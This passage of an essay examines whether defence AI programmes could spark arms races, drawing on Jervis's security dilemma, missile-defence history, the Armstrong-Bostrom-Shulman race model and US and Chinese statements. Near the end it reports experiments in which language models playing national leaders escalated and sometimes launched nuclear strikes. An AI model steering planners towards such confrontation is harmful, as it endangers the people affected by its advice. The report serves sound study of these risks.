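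Ministries can avoid some of this by ordering protection before they know the exact threat, as with air filters, or by designing equipment so that engineers can replace its software without rebuilding the rest. A slow programme can also be worthwhile if the vulnerable period is long. One that delivers full protection in year 11 of a 20-year period shortens it by 45%, and would be worthwhile even if it raised the yearly hazard by 80%. But if civilian researchers would have ended the period after ten years anyway, the same programme arrives a year too late, and any hazard it added brings no benefit in return.

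## Whether such programmes would set off an arms race

A defence programme can also increase the risk by alarming other countries. A general who hears that a foreign government is building sensors to find secret virus laboratories may recommend new weapons, which would alarm the foreign government.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders can put bars on their windows without worrying anyone except burglars, but states often can't protect themselves without worrying other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

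Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, but a state that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about whether the United States could safely fall behind. Opponents of the programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters said that if the Soviets built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

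The strength of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis suggests asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. His argument is verbal, but a simple sum shows how it works. Suppose country A spends $100 million on new forces, and each country then spends *k* dollars to offset every new dollar from the other. If *k* is below 1, total spending in millions of dollars is

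100 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 100 ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *k* = 0.5, each response is half the size of the one before it, so the responses shrink towards zero and the two countries spend $200 million in total. Total spending grows without limit if *k* = 1.1, because each response is then 10% larger than the last.

The other variable is whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was defensive or offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis agrees that many weapons fit neither category, but he thinks some are almost purely defensive, such as systems that warn of an attack and fortifications, which can't cross a border as tanks can. If a country relies on those, its neighbours have less reason to arm, and they will probably get some warning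 if its plans change.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case: arms races are likely and states have reasons to strike first | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably all be fairly safe |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | The safest case |

Nuclear weapons reverse part of this logic. Under mutual assured destruction, a side that could protect its cities would be free to attack, so Jervis counts city defences as mainly offensive. He counts warning systems and hardened missile silos as purely defensive, because they don't make it easier to strike first.

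Leaders can also misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Before 1914, most expected a quick war that the attacker would win, and they built up their armies and prepared to strike early. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders a strong advantage. Similarly, leaders who believe AI favours the attacker may start an arms race even if they are wrong.

### How threatening different defence systems look

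The table applies Jervis's two variables to five uses of defence AI. He classified warning systems and anti-submarine weapons himself, but the other classifications are rough judgements based on his reasoning.

| System | Who has the advantage | Whether a rival can tell its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogen surveillance at home | Probably the attacker, because a virus can spread before anyone detects it | Mostly, if laboratories publish their methods |
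| Software repair | Unclear, because it depends on how quickly owners install patches | Only once the repair is public |
| Missile-launch warning | The defender, because it helps a country retaliate after an attack | Mostly, unless the same data guides interceptors |
| Submarine tracking | The attacker, if the tracking is reliable | With difficulty, because navies also hunt submarines that carry no nuclear missiles |
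| Mass surveillance abroad | Probably the attacker, because it could locate leaders, weapons and laboratories | Hardly at all |

Testing a city's own sewage for viruses threatens nobody abroad. A secret vaccine is more worrying, because a government that had vaccinated its own people could release the virus with less fear of harming them. Jervis describes the same objection to city defences. A government can remove most of the worry by publishing the vaccine's design.

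Publishing a patch for a software flaw also protects rivals who use the same program, and the publisher can no longer exploit the flaw against anyone who installs the patch. An intelligence agency that finds the flaw and keeps it secret can use it as a weapon. Foreign governments have no way to count the flaws kept secret, although they can count the published patches.

Missile submarines are hard to find, so they let a country retaliate even after it has lost its land-based missiles. AI that could pick out their faint sounds would weaken that ability to retaliate. Jervis suggests that a peaceful state could show its intentions by giving up anti-submarine research, but he says the state needs this research to find out whether its own submarines are safe, and may also need to protect merchant ships from ordinary attack submarines. He thinks a navy could, with difficulty, design forces to protect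 merchant ships without endangering the other side's missile submarines.

Missile tracking can mean detecting a rocket after launch, which helps a country respond to an attack, or following mobile launchers before they fire, which helps it destroy them first. A rival may not be able to tell which of these a new image classifier is for.

Domestic surveillance threatens a country's own citizens more than it threatens other states. A worldwide system like Turchin's AI Police would alarm foreign governments far more, because it would need sensors in their laboratories. They would have to trust its owner not to use the information for anything else.

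### Missile defence from 1972 to Golden Dome

Missile defence provides the longest record of how rivals react to a system its owner calls protective. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow. The United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, partly so that some would get through and partly because extra warheads let planners cover more targets cheaply. The Soviet Union later did the same.

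The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they agreed to reduce this to one. Fujimoto and Benz describe the treaty as one of several meant to remove or limit what made both sides less stable. With almost no defences to overcome, neither country needed more missiles to retaliate. Both still added warheads for more than a decade, so limiting defences wasn't enough to end the arms race.

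In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to build a shield against Soviet missiles, partly in space. Soviet leaders condemned it and paid for research into their own defences and into ways of getting around an American one. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the two sides came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. The two sides still signed major treaties in 1987 and 1991.

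Soviet documents that later became public suggest that many of the countermeasures had begun before SDI and that the Soviet Union did not respond to it with a huge build-up. Historians still disagree about whether SDI pushed the Soviet Union to negotiate, delayed the treaties, or mattered little compared with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and a weak economy. The United States never built the shield, so the episode shows only how a rival reacted to a plan.

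The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush said the country needed protection from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But Russia had signed another treaty to reduce deployed warheads three weeks earlier, and its arsenal kept shrinking.

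In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, including a manoeuvring hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. They are designed to get around interceptors instead of overwhelming them with numbers. Soviet engineers had worked on an earlier glider in the 1980s, so the withdrawal can't be the only cause.

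By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. If their operators fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage 11 warheads, a tiny share of Russia's arsenal. Russia was therefore reacting mainly to what the system might become, or using it to justify weapons it wanted anyway, and the new weapons are consistent with both explanations.

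China has more reason to worry than Russia because it has fewer warheads. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. As a simplified example, if a first strike destroyed 90% of either arsenal and a missile shield then stopped 50 of the remaining warheads, about 10 Chinese warheads would get through, compared with about 450 Russian ones.

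Wu Riqiang, a nuclear scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, calculated in 2020 that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike was far from assured. China has since roughly doubled its arsenal. Missile defence is one plausible reason, but accurate American conventional missiles, a possible war over Taiwan and a wish for higher status could also explain the growth. Chinese leaders have published too little about their reasoning to establish which of these reasons mattered.

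In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Unlike the 44 existing interceptors, it is openly meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller states. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the plan deeply destabilising. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking absolute security at other countries' expense. The Kremlin's spokesman first called the shield a sovereign American matter, but also said the two countries needed to resume talks on strategic stability. Russia and China had begun their latest nuclear programmes before 2025, so Golden Dome didn't start them, but it could make them larger.

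Diplomats have not found a replacement for the old limits. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. China refuses to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

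There is fairly good evidence that rivals look for ways around a defence, but weaker evidence that defences make them build larger arsenals, since Russia's shrank after 2002. The Cold War cases are also open to a more basic doubt, because Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. If the superpowers armed because of a deeper conflict, even defences that nobody could mistake for offensive weapons would not have stopped them from arming. A defence AI programme could likewise worsen a rivalry it did not cause, and in that case cancelling the programme would not end the rivalry.

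### A model of the race to build AI

Countries in a race may also neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how this could happen when several teams try to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, a team's capability affects its chance of winning more than reducing precautions can.

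A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it makes a difference only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss are equal when

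*se* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*en*)

At that point no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues use similar reasoning for teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and for teams that know everybody's. When teams know everybody's capability, the winner's safety depends on *Δ*, its lead in capability over the next most capable team. The winner can take more precautions if the lead is large.

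| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster when *µ* is small | Risk when *µ* is larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | *µ* ÷ (*en*) | 1 − *µ* ÷ (*en*), if *µ* < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ* ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ ÷ [(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ* ÷ *e* | 1 − *µ* ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)], if *µ* < *e* | 1 − *µ* ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |

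The equations give the following risks of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and for three variations on that case.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
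| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Nobody can measure *e* or *µ* for a real race, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they do show what raises or lowers the risk. Less enmity reduces it, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than recklessness. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when *µ* is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, with *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

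Surprisingly, information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut corners to stay ahead. In the model, the danger is never greater when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, than when they know something. But if teams already know their own capabilities, telling each other about them can reduce the danger when enmity and *µ* are both low, as the second row of the table shows.

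This result does not necessarily count against mutual monitoring between states, because the model's teams learn only about capability. They can't see how careful a rival is or agree to slow down together, and treaty inspectors would try to make both possible. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that better coordination could let teams escape the equilibrium.

Several other simplifications limit what the model can show. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, no team can buy more capability, and each team chooses its safety level only once. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The paper mentions refinements such as uncertain information and a race that develops over time.

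Later researchers have changed some of these assumptions. In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a race with many rounds, in which developers copy whichever strategy seems most successful. Whether developers cut corners depended on how soon someone could win and how likely a shortcut was to end badly. Regulation helped under some of these conditions but not others, so a rule that suits a short race may be a mistake in a long one.

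The most important quantity for defence programmes may be enmity, *e*. A country might consider a rival's lead in military AI almost as bad as a disaster, but it would usually welcome a rival's vaccine against a pandemic virus if the rival shared it. When *e* is close to zero, the model predicts complete safety in all but the closest or weakest races, so it gives little reason to fear a reckless race to build shared protection. A military AI project that competes with existing companies is different because it adds a team and may also increase enmity.

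### What American and Chinese officials say

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI, and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton also oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will consult AI companies, religious organisations, consumers and others. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

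Clayton has argued directly for racing. He told The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). A few days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that it would be unwise to back away while other countries continued (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). After the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

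Clayton's argument depends on how long a lead lasts. Coming second might be disastrous if the first country to build a superintelligence could prevent anyone else from catching up, but it is much less serious if rivals can catch up in four to seven months, as open-weight models have recently done on cyber tasks. Even a lead of months could still matter if the leader used it to disarm everyone else. Clayton doesn't explain in his published remarks which situation he expects.

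Hindustan Times reports that the force will also examine threats to biosecurity, water, energy and emergency services. Its charter proposes studying whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. Clayton says the government can promote AI and safety together, as it did with aviation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

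The programme's mixed aims make it hard for other countries to interpret. An intelligence chief leads it, the defence secretary is a member, and Trump has told it to keep America ahead. A Chinese official who heard about a new American system for detecting engineered viruses might reasonably wonder whether it also had a military purpose. The Justice Department has formed a related task force, whose founding memorandum says American leadership in AI must be "safeguarded against compromise". National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's work as coordinating law enforcement, protecting American technology and supporting innovation.

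China says publicly that countries should cooperate. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". It didn't name China, but Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded the next day that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". Tseng (2026) quotes her in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, an article for The Epoch Times, a newspaper very critical of the Chinese government.

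Mao's statement doesn't show that China would hold back its own military AI. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in sharing technology, and calling for cooperation requires little of it. Generous and colleagues claim that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the armed forces and that the United States has nothing comparable. American officials can use this claim to argue for a closer partnership with their own companies. China can then cite that partnership to justify its own, so the race can continue even if neither government is lying.

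Generous and colleagues also accept that their plan to develop a wider range of ways to strike back could add to the race. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the country's ability to retaliate, even if AI weakened its existing weapons, but they call a destabilising arms race "the obvious risk".

By Jervis's reasoning, a weapon that can only retaliate is less threatening than one that can destroy a rival's missiles before launch. Rivals could relax if they knew the new weapons could only retaliate, but they have to prepare for the worst if the designs are secret. Making the designs public would let rivals look for countermeasures.

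Commercial competition could drive the race even if governments were cautious. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Kissinger and Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI and competing with each other. A defence programme that buys commercial models may therefore speed up the race only slightly. It would have a larger effect if it gave companies large contracts for weapons, or prompted a rival government to do the same.

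Advice from AI could also make governments more aggressive. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree, and most launched nuclear strikes on rare occasions. The models are now old and no real lives were at stake, but a planner who asks a chatbot how to respond to a foreign programme may still get advice that leans towards confrontation.

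### Making protective programmes less threatening

A government can publish what a protective system finds and how it works. The asteroid project LINEAR sent its observations to an international centre. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence, which let foreign companies start work on vaccines within days.

There is good evidence that sharing defensive work openly speeds up protection, but much less that it reduces rivalry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States and China were soon arguing about where the virus came from. Openness about declared work also can't show that a country has no secret work. From 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged information about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret weapons programme. Publishing software fixes also lets attackers study them.

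In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least a day before testing long-range missiles. Russia said it would keep sending these notices even when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The arrangement has survived because both sides benefit and neither gives up much.

A notice helps only if it reaches the right person. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crew, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers worked out that there was no threat.

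Joint warning centres have been harder to set up. American and Russian officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado at the end of 1999, because both governments feared that the Y2K software bug might cause false alarms. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never did. Colorado shows that rivals can share warnings for a few weeks when they fear the same thing. A shared centre for outbreaks or runaway AI agents would probably need an equally obvious common danger.

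A government can promise that a protective sensor won't help to choose targets. The ABM Treaty had a similar rule for early-warning radars, because they can also help to guide interceptors. It required countries to build new ones on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for defending the interior.

In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The rule worked, though slowly, because satellite images could show where the radar was and which way it faced.

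A promise about how software will be used is hard to check. If an agency trains a model to find flooded buildings, it can later train a copy to find missile launchers, and nothing visible from space would change. Governments would do better to limit things that outsiders can inspect. For instance, they could install pathogen sensors only in their own sewage plants, or give a civilian agency sole control of the data and let foreign scientists visit. These limits would make the sensors less useful against a secret laboratory abroad, but they would give other countries less reason to arm in response.
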